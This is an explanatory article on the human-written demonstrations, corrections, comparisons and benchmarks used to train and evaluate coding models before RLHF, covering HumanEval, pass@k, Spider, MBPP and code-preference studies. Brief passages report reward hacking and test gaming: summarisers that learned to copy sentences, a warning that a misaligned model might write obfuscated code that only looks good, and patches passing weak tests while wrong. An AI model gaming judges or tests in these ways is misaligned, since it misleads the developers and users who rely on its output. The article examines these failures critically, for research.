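# Human preference data for coding models before RLHF became standard

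## What human data for a coding model consists of

Human data for a coding model is material that people produce, usually for pay, to teach a language model to write programs or to measure how well it writes them. It includes example programs and explanations, corrections of faulty code, and judgements of which of two programs is better. Most of a coding model's training text is code that programmers wrote for their own purposes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained OpenAI's Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public GitHub repositories. Developers add far smaller amounts of paid human data to bring the model's output closer to what users ask for.

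### One request and what a person can add to it

Take a small request: write a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in their original order. For the list [3, 1, 3, 2, 1] it should return [3, 1, 2]. The most direct contribution a person can make is to answer the request:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in result:
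            result.append(x)
    return result
```

A demonstration is an example answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. It may come with a sentence or two of explanation.

The person may also write a correction, which is an edited version of the model's output. Suppose the body of the model's function is `return list(set(items))`. A Python set holds each item only once, so the duplicates disappear, but a set has no fixed order, and the example list comes back as [1, 2, 3]. The person changes the line to `return list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which works because a Python dictionary keeps its keys in the order they were added. The idea of collecting corrections predates its use with code. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) cites earlier work that asked people what a dialogue system should have said instead and continued training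 on their replies.

Finally, the person may write nothing and instead judge which of two answers to the same request is better. This judgement is called a comparison. For example, the loop and the dictionary version both return the right list for the example in the request. The dictionary version is shorter, and much faster on a long list because the loop searches its own output again for every new item. But the dictionary version stops with an error if the items are themselves lists, while the loop handles them. The user has not said which of these differences matters more, so the person has to guess. In a recent study, *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 annotators compared pairs of solutions to Python problems that differed along one axis, such as the amount of commenting, and three annotators judged each pair.

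Comparisons are attractive because, as Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. This argument has some force for code. Chen and colleagues considered training on a set of high-quality, bug-free programs, but remarked that most people find bug-free code difficult to write, so developers might do better to filter existing code than to commission it. But a comparison contains less information than a demonstration because, as Lambert points out, the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative shown. A judge who sees `list(set(items))` next to a function that crashes will reasonably pick the first, even though it is still wrong.

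The people who produce human data for coding models are roughly either crowdworkers or contract programmers. Model developers recruit crowdworkers through online platforms for short tasks and often pay them per task. They hire contract programmers for their programming skill, directly or through an agency.

### From base model to RLHF

Each kind of human data enters training at a particular step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the now-familiar order of these steps.

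Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to continue text or code. Given the request about duplicates, a base model may well write the function, but it may also write a second exercise, since exercises on the web often appear in series. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to reproduce chosen example answers, adjusting its parameters so that each demonstration becomes a more probable continuation of its request. Answers that a person has corrected can also serve as examples. Researchers call SFT instruction tuning when it uses many pairs of instructions and answers and aims to produce a model that follows requests in general.

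Supervised fine-tuning can use existing code instead of solutions from hired writers. Chen and colleagues collected about 10,000 problems from programming-contest and interview-preparation sites and about 40,000 from the automated tests of open-source projects. They removed the problems that Codex could not solve in 100 attempts and fine-tuned on the existing correct solutions. After fine-tuning, the largest model solved 37.7% of the problems in their benchmark on the first attempt, up from 28.8%.

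The developers next collect comparisons. They have the fine-tuned model generate several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. The developers then train a separate model, called the reward model (or, in Anthropic's papers, the preference model), to score each answer so that preferred answers score higher (a later section gives the formula). They use this model in place of human judges because reinforcement learning needs scores for a very large number of answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dismissed direct human scoring as prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

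In the last step, the model answers new requests for which nobody has written a solution, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

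The reward model learns what the judges reward, which can differ from what the developers intended. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that copied whole sentences from the source, and called them "smart copiers". They suspected that some judges had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Chen and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with code, where a capable but misaligned model trained on user approval might write obfuscated programs that look good even on careful inspection.

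### Unit tests, HumanEval and pass@k

With code, though, nobody has to rely on looks alone. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on set inputs and checks the results. For the function above, one might write:

```python
assert unique([3, 1, 3, 2, 1]) == [3, 1, 2]
assert unique([]) == []
```

The faulty version with the set fails the first line. It would have passed if the only test had been the list [1, 1, 2], because the standard Python interpreter happens to return small whole numbers from a set in ascending order.

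Before 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping sequences of words. But two programs can do the same job and share hardly any text, as when one uses a loop and the other a dictionary. Chen and colleagues found that programs that disagreed with the reference on some input often had higher BLEU scores than programs equivalent to it. They argued for measuring functional correctness instead, which counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests.

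The Codex team released HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that serves as human data for measuring models rather than training them. Each problem gives the model a function's name and arguments and a docstring, a short English description of what the function should do. The problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. People wrote them by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already contained solutions to problems from many public sources. The team ran the generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because the programs were not known to be safe.

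The score on HumanEval is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs that the model generates for a problem passes all its tests. One could generate exactly k programs and look, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n programs, more than k, counted the number c that passed, and calculated how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one success:

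pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then averaged over all problems.

Suppose a model writes five versions of the function that removes duplicates, and two of them pass. A random pick succeeds in 2 cases out of 5, so pass@1 is 40%. There are ten ways to pick two versions, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 70%. There are also ten ways to pick three, and only one contains only failures, so pass@3 is 90%. Chen and colleagues showed that treating the picks as independent consistently underestimates the true value. In this example, it would give 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, for pass@2.

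Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, solved none. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on generating code in several programming languages, still uses the HumanEval protocol and the same estimator as its primary metric.

The higher figure applies only if something can pick out the working program, as the tests did in the experiment. A programmer using autocomplete has no tests for a function she has not yet written, and she wants to see one suggestion. The fine-tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 samples on 77.5% of the problems, but when Chen and colleagues picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct on only 44.5%. On about a third of the problems, then, this method missed a working program that the model had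 written. A person or reward model that judged code well could choose better on those problems.

### What running the code cannot settle

Summaries cannot be checked this way. Stiennon and colleagues chose summarisation partly because they thought the quality of a summary was difficult to measure without human judgement, and they noted that ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, had drawn criticism for tracking those judgements poorly. Lambert makes the same distinction in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, where he says that a passing test gives a notion of "correct" and that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. A verifiable reward is a training signal computed by a check such as a unit test, with no human or learned judge.

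Some qualities of code can be tested automatically, while others need human judgment. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the qualities that lead developers to prefer one solution to another. Tests can check correctness and, with large enough inputs, catch slow programs. People have to judge readability, as well as the English text that accompanies code. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to write docstrings for existing functions, they graded 1,640 of them by hand because they had no automatic way to do it.

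Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence than it seems, even of correctness. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to the HumanEval problems and found that nearly all scores fell, by up to 19.3% at pass@1 and 28.9% at pass@100, because the few original tests had missed errors in some programs. Chen and colleagues knew of this risk from research on automatic bug repair, where many proposed repairs had passed weak test suites by deleting the feature that failed.

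### The period and its record

Researchers developed the method of learning from comparisons between 2017 and 2020 on tasks that did not involve code. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They were targeting tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using 5,000 comparisons for style tasks and 60,000 for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues improved the summaries and more closely monitored the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

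The Codex paper of July 2021 suggested RLHF for code as possible further work, in which labellers would judge whether a program was correct and helpful, perhaps with the help of testing tools. InstructGPT followed in March 2022 as a general assistant, with very few instructions about code in its fine-tuning data. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT that November and said it was trained with RLHF, using "the same methods as InstructGPT". From then on, RLHF was a usual part of building an assistant. Hired people's work on code is hardest to trace in the years up to ChatGPT's release.

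The surviving evidence consists of research papers, dataset documentation and press reports. Research papers describe methods and give counts, though each laboratory decides what to include in its own. Dataset documentation can be more exact where the data is public. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), a later example of good documentation, released a benchmark of 1,364 code preference tasks and identifies which labels came from checks of correctness, efficiency and security and which came from its 18 annotators. Press reports cover hiring and pay, which papers tend to treat briefly, but they often rely on unnamed sources.

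Laboratories have never published most of the data on code that they commissioned. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and finds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to release the results. OpenAI put its instructions to the InstructGPT labellers online in 2022 but later deleted them, and they remain available only because Lambert recovered a copy. A paper's failure to mention paid programmers is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory had none. Similarly, the Codex paper's remark about RLHF is better evidence of when the idea was discussed publicly than of when OpenAI did any work on it.

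## Paying people to write programs, descriptions and corrections

Because the laboratories' own data is mostly private, the clearest accounts of how people write data for code models come from research datasets published between 2017 and 2021. For each dataset, researchers had to decide whether people would write code or only describe existing code. Describing code takes less skill, and researchers can check the code before anyone starts work, but it limits the dataset to programs that somebody has already written or that a machine can generate.

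### Describing code that already exists

WikiSQL is an extreme case, since its workers needed no programming knowledge. For *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) collected tables from Wikipedia and, for each table, generated six random queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They used a template to turn each query into a crude English question. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, saw the crude questions and the first four rows of the table, and rewrote each question in natural English. Two other workers then judged whether the new question meant the same as the crude one. The researchers dropped a question if both checkers rejected it or if it was within ten character edits of the crude version.

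This produced 80,654 questions about 24,241 tables, but the paper does not say how many workers took part. A question that one of the two checkers rejected could stay in the dataset. The queries are probably the bigger weakness. Each one takes a single column from a single table and filters its rows, so a model could not learn from WikiSQL how to combine tables, however well the workers wrote their questions.

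*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) started from real programs instead. The researchers downloaded accepted C++ solutions to the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and recruited 59 Mechanical Turk workers to write pseudocode, an informal English version of each line. For the line `if(A[min_i] > A[j]) { min_i = j; }`, the pseudocode is "set min_i to j if A[min_i] > A[j]". The workers had to be able to read C++, and the researchers were surprised to find enough such people on Mechanical Turk. They found them by holding a qualification round and inspecting the workers' first attempts by hand.

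The dataset has 18,356 programs for 677 problems, along with test cases from the contest site. The tests can confirm that a program works, but nobody can run pseudocode, so mistakes in it are harder to catch. For example, one line of code compares a string with the word "half", but the pseudocode describes the comparison only as "s is half", and the researchers' system tried dividing s by two. The researchers also kept all the work of seven workers out of training to see how much a writer's habits mattered. The system's first attempt succeeded on 30.7% of those workers' programs and 17.8% of programs for problems absent from training, so new problems seem to have been a bigger obstacle than new writers.

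For *NL2Bash*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) hired ten freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for skilled work. All of them were familiar with Bash, the usual command language of Linux. They searched forums, tutorials and course pages for useful one-line commands. They copied each command and either copied a one-sentence description from the page or wrote their own. They averaged 50 pairs an hour, so the whole collection of 12,609 pairs would have taken about 250 hours.

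Cleaning scripts then removed commands that broke the documented syntax or used features outside the project's scope, which left 9,305 pairs. The scripts could not check whether a description was accurate. In a sample of 100 examples, the researchers found four whose one-sentence description was hard to interpret. The collection overrepresents `find`, a tool for locating files, because the researchers began by asking only for commands that use it. `find` appears 6,268 times, and the next most common tool appears 1,047 times.

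Programmers describe what they want on Stack Overflow, and others reply with code. In *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2018) built the dataset CoNaLa from these exchanges. In one of their examples, a programmer asks how to remove duplicates from a list. Only some of the code in the answers does this, while the rest imports libraries, sets up variables or shows output. The annotator therefore marked the words that stated the goal, the lines that achieved it and any lines needed as preparation, and then rewrote the goal to mention the variables in the code.

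CoNaLa's research team labelled its original set themselves instead of hiring workers. All the authors tried the task and wrote rules for difficult cases. They then discarded their trial annotations, and one of them labelled everything again. This person found 152 of 418 Python questions and 102 of 200 Java questions suitable, which yielded 527 Python pairs and 330 Java pairs. The team used these to train a classifier that could extract more pairs automatically. They warned that an annotator can mistake an unusual solution for a wrong one, or overlook some of several correct answers. With a single annotator, there is no agreement rate to show how often this happened. *MCoNaLa* (2022) extended the approach to questions in languages other than English, which required annotators who were native speakers of the language and proficient in English and Python.

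Paying people only to mark a description that a programmer has already written is cheaper still. Eberhart, LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments*, wanted the short phrase in a comment that sums up what a C or C++ function does. They paid five programmers on Upwork about $30 an hour, and each needed 5.8 hours on average for 1,000 functions, which comes to about 17 cents per function. They paid Mechanical Turk workers, who did not have to know any programming, five cents per function. For a million functions with five marks each, the researchers estimated a cost of $870,000 for programmers and $250,000 for non-programmers. The task suited non-programmers because it mostly involved ignoring irrelevant text, which is much easier than explaining code in one's own words.

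### Writing the code as well

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that WikiSQL's queries were too simple. For *Spider*, they had people write both the questions and the SQL. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours on 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries for 200 databases. They could browse a database's tables in a web tool and run their queries before submitting them. For each database they wrote 20 to 50 questions, and their queries had to cover a list of SQL features, including joins between tables and nested queries. They also had to avoid vague questions such as "What is the most popular class?", where "popular" could refer to either ratings or enrolment.

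A different student then reviewed the SQL in each pair, native English speakers corrected the questions and paraphrased some of them, and the most experienced annotator settled doubtful cases. Finally, a script ran all the queries. Spider averaged about ten questions per hour of work, a fifth of the NL2Bash rate, though its hours include building the databases and reviewing the work.

Even so, many errors remained. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) tested a new labelling method on 240 questions from Spider's development set, for which it needed reliable answers. The paper corrected the SQL for 61 of them, about a quarter, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. A query can run as valid SQL and still answer a different question from the one it is paired with.

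Spider's students invented questions for databases that they were looking at. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), the report on a contest in translating English into Bash, describes a dataset that began with nearly 1,000 real requests, which people had typed into Tellina, a public web tool for finding Bash commands. Three programmers wrote commands to fulfil them, using memory, the manual or a web search, and most requests ended up with more than one acceptable command. About 700 requests remained after filtering. This reverses the NL2Bash procedure, in which freelancers browsed for commands. Starting from real requests probably comes closer to what users want, but someone has to solve each problem, including the awkward ones that a freelancer could skip.

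Of these datasets, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) is the closest to the demonstrations used for today's assistants. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) recruited people with basic knowledge of Python from Google's internal pool of crowdworkers. Each worker made up a small problem and wrote a short description, a function that solved it and three tests. The description had to be clear enough for another person to write the program without asking questions. Workers could use the internet and collaborate, as long as their answers were different enough. Tests of unusual inputs were welcome but not required. The dataset has 974 problems, and the median solution length is five lines. The paper does not report the number of workers.

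Austin and colleagues confirmed automatically that every solution passed its own tests. But the same person had written both, so this check could not catch a misunderstanding they shared. When the researchers inspected the problems, they found vague descriptions (one said only to find the number of squares in a rectangle), functions with odd inputs, and tests that checked for something the description had not mentioned. They checked and edited a subset by hand, which gave 426 verified problems. In a sample of 100 that they compared before and after editing, they had changed the description in 56 and the tests in 30. Their largest model solved 63 of the original versions and 79 of the edited ones. Only about two of the 16 extra successes were on unedited problems, so most of the gain seems to be due to clearer problems.

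Three tests were also too few to catch some wrong programs. One problem asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The model's solutions removed every occurrence and still passed, because no test string contained the character more than twice. When the researchers wrote tougher tests for 50 problems, the number solved fell from 33 to 29. By this estimate, about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong.

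### What the model learns from an example

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a request x and an example answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L(θ) = − [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))]

where p is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the next token of the example after the request and all the earlier tokens of the answer. Training sums or averages this loss over all the examples.

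Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If training raises the middle probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43.

The sum includes only the answer's tokens. Chen and colleagues likewise excluded the prompt's tokens from the loss when they fine-tuned Codex. The model still uses the request to predict the answer, but it is not trained to predict the request itself. If it were, much of the training signal could go into imitating how people phrase their problems.

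Austin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on just 374 MBPP problems for 100 training steps. For most model sizes, this increased the share of problems solved by at least one of 80 samples by about ten percentage points compared with few-shot prompting, where the request includes a few worked examples. The models probably learned what kind of answer the problems called for and used knowledge they already had, since 374 short functions are unlikely to have taught them much Python.

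The loss is a poor measure of correctness, though, because it compares the model's predictions with one particular answer. Zhong and colleagues gave the example of a query for males older than 18, which can check age or sex first with the same result. If the demonstration checks age first, the loss penalises a model that gives the other order more probability. Similarly, if the demonstration for removing duplicates uses a loop, a model that gives the dictionary version more probability has a high loss even though its program would have worked. With enough varied examples, the model can learn to give some probability to both versions, but in a small dataset inconsistent choices are mostly noise. Yu and colleagues therefore made Spider's writers agree on one SQL pattern wherever several were equivalent.

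The other way around this is to run the code. Zhong and colleagues were already using a verifiable reward in 2017. They first trained their model on example queries, then used reinforcement learning for the part of the query that filters rows. The model received +1 if its query returned the correct result, −1 if it returned a wrong one and −2 if it was not valid SQL. The share of queries with the correct result rose modestly, from 57.1% to 59.4%.

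The loss also doesn't reflect how much a mistake matters. In the loop version of the function, leaving out the word `not` makes it return an empty list every time, while renaming `result` throughout doesn't change what the function does. Yet the loss can be larger for the renaming, because it affects more tokens. Training also always supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the model isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. The training text was written by somebody else and doesn't show which parts of the model's own attempts were wrong.

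The loss also cannot distinguish a good example from a bad one. Chen and colleagues trained a model to write docstrings, and it clearly imitated careless programmers, writing in one docstring, "I just found this function online".

### Codex-S and the use of existing code

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on roughly 50,000 problems that already had solutions, and called the result Codex-S. The commissioned datasets in which people wrote programs all had far fewer problems.

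The main difficulty was getting tests. Contest sites often hide their full test suites, so the team built tests from the examples in the problem statements and submitted incorrect solutions to the sites to extract further cases. For the open-source projects, the team ran each project's own automated tests and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function called, so that each recording could become a unit test. This yielded far fewer problems than the millions of functions available, partly because many inputs and outputs were objects that the team could not save and restore outside the project.

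The contest problems required algorithms, while the traced functions, mostly building blocks of command-line tools, required the model to follow a description closely. The team dropped problems that Codex could not solve, which removed those with misleading descriptions but also those that were too hard. Across model sizes, Codex-S beat Codex by an average of 6.5 percentage points at pass@1 and 15.1 points at pass@100.

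People wrote all of this code, but the paper gives no sign that OpenAI paid them to. The human work it describes in detail was writing HumanEval and grading docstrings, both for evaluation. The paper reveals little about OpenAI's products, since Chen and colleagues say the production models descended from the research models in the paper but do not describe how the company trained them. OpenAI reportedly hired contract programmers at a later stage, in 2022.

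Others copied this method. *PanGu-Coder* (2022) fine-tuned a code model on contest problems and on 49,000 functions from Python repositories with automated tests. There was little reason to pay people for ordinary solutions when so much tested code was free. But public code could not supply explanations addressed to a user or comments on the model's own mistakes.

### Written feedback on the model's code

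Austin and colleagues tried such comments in a small experiment in 2021, in which people helped the model through conversation on 50 problems from the edited MBPP set. After each failed attempt, the participant could write a one-sentence hint, up to four in total. Hints could include variable names and short expressions but not complete lines of code. In one case, the model's function for detecting duplicates compared every item with itself, and the participant told the model to start the second loop one position later.

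The model solved 30% of the problems on its own, 55% after one hint and over 65% after four. One hint helped more than giving the model five attempts. It had never solved ten of the problems without help.

Some of this improvement came from clarifying the request, because the participants could study the tests. One problem asked for the most common words in a dictionary, but only the tests showed that the function should return exactly four, in descending order. The model had also been given the tests but failed to infer this requirement, so the participant stated it explicitly. The experiment therefore measured a mixture of debugging and better specification. It also did not change the model, which would make the same mistake the next time someone asked.

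Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, used written feedback to train CodeGen-Mono, an open code model with 6.1 billion parameters. They selected MBPP problems for which the model had produced no correct program and hired annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Each annotator picked a faulty program that looked easy to fix, wrote what was wrong and how to fix it, and then corrected the program with as few edits as possible. One program added up the three smallest numbers in a list, but the problem asked for the sum of the three smallest positive numbers. The annotator explained that the program had to ignore zero and negative numbers, and corrected it by adding one line.

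The researchers kept an annotation only if the corrected program passed all the tests, they read the feedback and found it accurate, and the correction changed less than half of the program. That left 195 sets of faulty program, feedback and correction. Annotators spent 27 minutes and earned $23 per sample on average, or about $51 an hour. At that rate, the 195 samples cost roughly $4,500.

The researchers first fine-tuned one copy of the model to correct programs, using the faulty program and the feedback as input and the human correction as the target. This copy then used human feedback to correct faulty programs for other problems, and the researchers kept the corrections that passed the tests. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model to produce these corrected programs from the problem description alone, so users of the final model do not have to supply feedback.

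On 100 test problems, the method raised pass@1 by ten percentage points, a relative gain of 38%. It also did better than fine-tuning on human-written corrections, and beat fine-tuning on MBPP's solutions by 14 points. These figures imply that the original model scored about 26%, the model trained on feedback about 36%, and the one trained on MBPP's solutions about 22%, which is worse than without fine-tuning. Austin and colleagues had seen gains from MBPP's solutions, but with different models and a different measure of success. One plausible explanation is that a corrected version of a model's own program is close to something it might have written anyway, whereas a solution written by someone else trains it towards an unfamiliar style.

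The content of the feedback mattered. Before any fine-tuning, the model fixed 13.8% of programs within ten attempts when given relevant feedback, and 4.0% when given feedback about something else. Feedback written by a language model led to much lower final scores than feedback written by people. Human feedback was less useful when it covered several bugs at once, and the annotators had deliberately chosen programs that were easy to repair, so the results may not apply to code that is harder to fix.

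Chen, Scheurer and colleagues argued that explaining a fault is often less work than repairing it, since a repair may involve restructuring the code, reading documentation and testing. Earlier researchers had people describe code instead of writing it for the same reason. But Chen and Scheurer's annotators both explained and repaired faults, and the 27 minutes cover the whole job, so the experiment does not show how much time feedback alone would have saved.

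## Asking people which piece of code is better

People can compare two short pieces of code in seconds, much faster than they can explain and repair a faulty program. But what their answer means depends largely on how the researcher sets up the comparison. The two pieces may differ in one respect or in many. The question may ask about preference, readability or correctness, and the judge may or may not be allowed to call a tie. Software-engineering researchers had tried most of these options before ChatGPT, usually to measure code quality or to test a theory about it.

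### Lines with the same meaning

Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, kept the meaning of the code constant to study why programmers write such repetitive code when programming languages offer so many ways to express the same computation. They suspected that programmers write partly for human readers and so choose familiar forms. For example, most people strongly prefer `i = i+1` to `i = 1+i`, although the two do the same thing.

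To measure familiarity, the researchers trained a simple language model on about 118 million tokens of Java from popular GitHub projects. The model predicts each token from the five before it. If it gives a token probability p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p, so a token with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Unfamiliar code has high surprisal because the model gives its tokens low probabilities.

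The researchers then rewrote lines from other projects. For the experiment with people, they swapped the two sides of a sum or product, swapped the two sides of a comparison such as `a <= b`, or added or removed parentheses that didn't affect the result. To preserve the meaning, they left out expressions with function calls, since one call can change a value that another part of the expression uses. They also left out sums of three or more floating-point numbers, because a computer rounds after each addition and the order can therefore affect the result.

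For each kind of change, they chose about 20 lines whose surprisal rose most and 20 whose surprisal fell most, which gave 160 pairs. Workers on Mechanical Turk each saw 80 pairs, with the order of the questions and of the two versions randomised. The instruction was "Please select which of the two following code segments you prefer", and one of the pairs was:

```java
outPacket = new byte[10 + length];
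outPacket = new byte[length + 10];
```

This was a forced choice with no option for a tie, so a judge who didn't care still had to pick a line. The data does not distinguish that pick from a strong preference. If 30 people split evenly on a pair, they may all be indifferent, or they may have firm but opposite habits.

Anyone can sign up for Mechanical Turk, so the researchers accepted only workers in the United States and Canada who had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had 99% of their work accepted. Workers also had to read some Java and answer three questions about it correctly. The researchers paid $12 an hour, or about five cents per comparison, based on an estimated five minutes for the test and 20 for the survey. The 180 attempts produced 60 completed surveys from different people, who had a median of 4.5 years' experience of Java. Those surveys contained 4,800 judgements, an average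 of 30 per pair.

One extra question checked whether people were paying attention. It offered a loop that continued while `i<length` and the same loop with `length>i`. The researchers considered the first version the obvious choice, and 50 of the 60 workers chose it. But these loops also do the same thing, so the other ten may have been inattentive or may just have preferred the second version. The researchers kept their answers, which made little difference to the results.

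Overall, the workers chose the version with the lower surprisal 61.9% of the time, where random picking would give 50%. When the researchers took a majority vote on each pair, the figure was 65.6%, or 105 of the 160 pairs. Voting helps because some of the individual quirks cancel out. The results varied a lot with the kind of change:

| Change to the line | Example | Pairs where the majority chose the lower-surprisal version |
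|---|---|---|
| Swap the sides of a comparison | `a <= b` becomes `b >= a` | 80% |
| Remove unnecessary parentheses | `a + (b * c)` becomes `a + b * c` | 67.5% |
| Swap the sides of a sum or product | `a + b` becomes `b + a` | 65% |
| Add unnecessary parentheses | `a + b * c` becomes `a + (b * c)` | 50% |

The workers tended to prefer the version with more parentheses, even when it had the higher surprisal. Parentheses make the order of evaluation easier to see, and readers may want more of them than programmers usually write. If so, a model trained only on existing code would learn how programmers write and miss some of what readers want. The overall agreement is probably higher than it would be for ordinary lines, because the researchers picked the pairs with the largest differences in surprisal.

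The experiment measured only which form people like when nothing else depends on the choice. It did not measure correctness, since no answer could be wrong. If the programmer had used the wrong variable in place of `length`, both lines would contain the same bug, and a worker who noticed it would still have to choose one. Casalnuovo and colleagues thought the results could support a tool that rewrites code into forms programmers prefer, but they did not train a model on the workers' answers.

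### Asking whether the code has a bug

Adriano and van der Hoek (2016), in *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, asked Mechanical Turk workers questions that had right answers. They took eight known bugs from open-source Java projects, each within a single method (a function that belongs to a class), and used templates to generate 129 questions about whether there was "any issue" with a particular loop, conditional, method call or variable that "might be related to the failure".

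Workers saw the code, a test it failed and the resulting error message. In one case, the test requested a time zone two hours and 15 minutes behind the reference time, and the program stopped because −15 minutes was "out of range". The question was about a check near the top of the method for an offset of zero. This check was harmless, but a later one rejected all negative minutes. Workers could answer yes, no or "I don't know", and had to give a confidence rating and a written explanation. The page had no tool for running the code, so they had to work out its behaviour by reading it.

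The screening test had five questions about what programs would output, and workers needed three correct answers to pass. Of the 1,698 people who took it, 648 passed. Only 57% of those who called themselves professional developers passed, which suggests that self-description is a poor substitute for a test. 497 people completed at least one set of three questions, and they earned a dollar per question and a dollar for the test.

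Twenty people answered each question, and the researchers compared three ways of combining the answers. Altogether, 25 of the 129 questions covered faulty lines.

| Rule for reporting a bug | Questions flagged | Correctly flagged | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many yes as no answers | 19 | 13 | 7 of 8 |
| At least five yes answers out of 20 | 36 | 19 | 8 of 8 |
| Among the top two in the method by number of yes answers | 19 | 15 | 8 of 8 |

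Ranking the questions within each method gave the best balance of bugs found and false alarms. This may be because people are less willing to say yes about difficult code, so even the faulty fragment gets few votes, though still more than its neighbours. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing which ones worked, and every method they showed contained a bug, so the same rules would probably do worse on code whose faults were not yet known.

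Answers from 133 non-students with perfect test scores produced correct flags 94% of the time, compared with 79% for the whole crowd. Answers with very short explanations tended to be less accurate. Workers became more accurate between their first and third questions, probably through practice.

The experiment cost $3,077, or about $385 per bug. Adriano and van der Hoek estimated that the smallest group able to find all the bugs would have cost $120 per bug, about three hours of a professional developer's pay, and they conceded that this might not be worthwhile for simple bugs. More answers could at least make the crowd more accurate about bugs, since somebody must be mistaken when people disagree about one. But people who disagree about `length + 10` may only have different tastes, and then a majority vote hides the minority's taste without correcting any error.

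### Patches that pass the same tests

A patch is a change to a program, often one that fixes a bug. *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2013) compared two systems that write patches automatically. GenProg makes random edits until the program passes all its tests. PAR, the researchers' own system, uses ten templates based on common patterns in more than 60,000 human-written patches, such as checking that an object exists before using it. PAR fixed 27 of 119 bugs and GenProg fixed 16, counting a bug as fixed if the patched program passed the tests.

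The researchers also showed patches to 89 students and 164 developers, without revealing which system had written them, and asked which they would accept as code reviewers. The judges found PAR's patches more acceptable. All the patches passed the tests, but they could still differ in other ways, including whether they were correct.

A patch can pass all the tests and still be wrong. One Mozilla program crashed when it tried to read an item at a nonexistent position in an array called `strings`. PAR's patch checks that the position is valid before reading the item. GenProg's patch replaces the line with one that never reads the array, even when the position is valid. It passes all the tests because none of them depends on that item, but a reviewer can see the problem by reading the code. Because such patches are common, *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019)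 recommends that a developer examine generated patches before use.

Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, doubted that PAR's judges could judge patches reliably. None of them had developed the software. They had the patch and a link to the bug report, and they read the program without running it, although tracing the cause of a bug often requires running the code. He thought their answers mainly showed whether a patch "looks good". This is a serious objection because PAR's templates come from human patches, so its output looks like what programmers are used to. Casalnuovo's workers favoured familiar forms even when nothing else differed. The Mozilla example shows that a patch can look familiar and also be the better one, but we can't tell from the overall vote which of these reasons led people to choose it.

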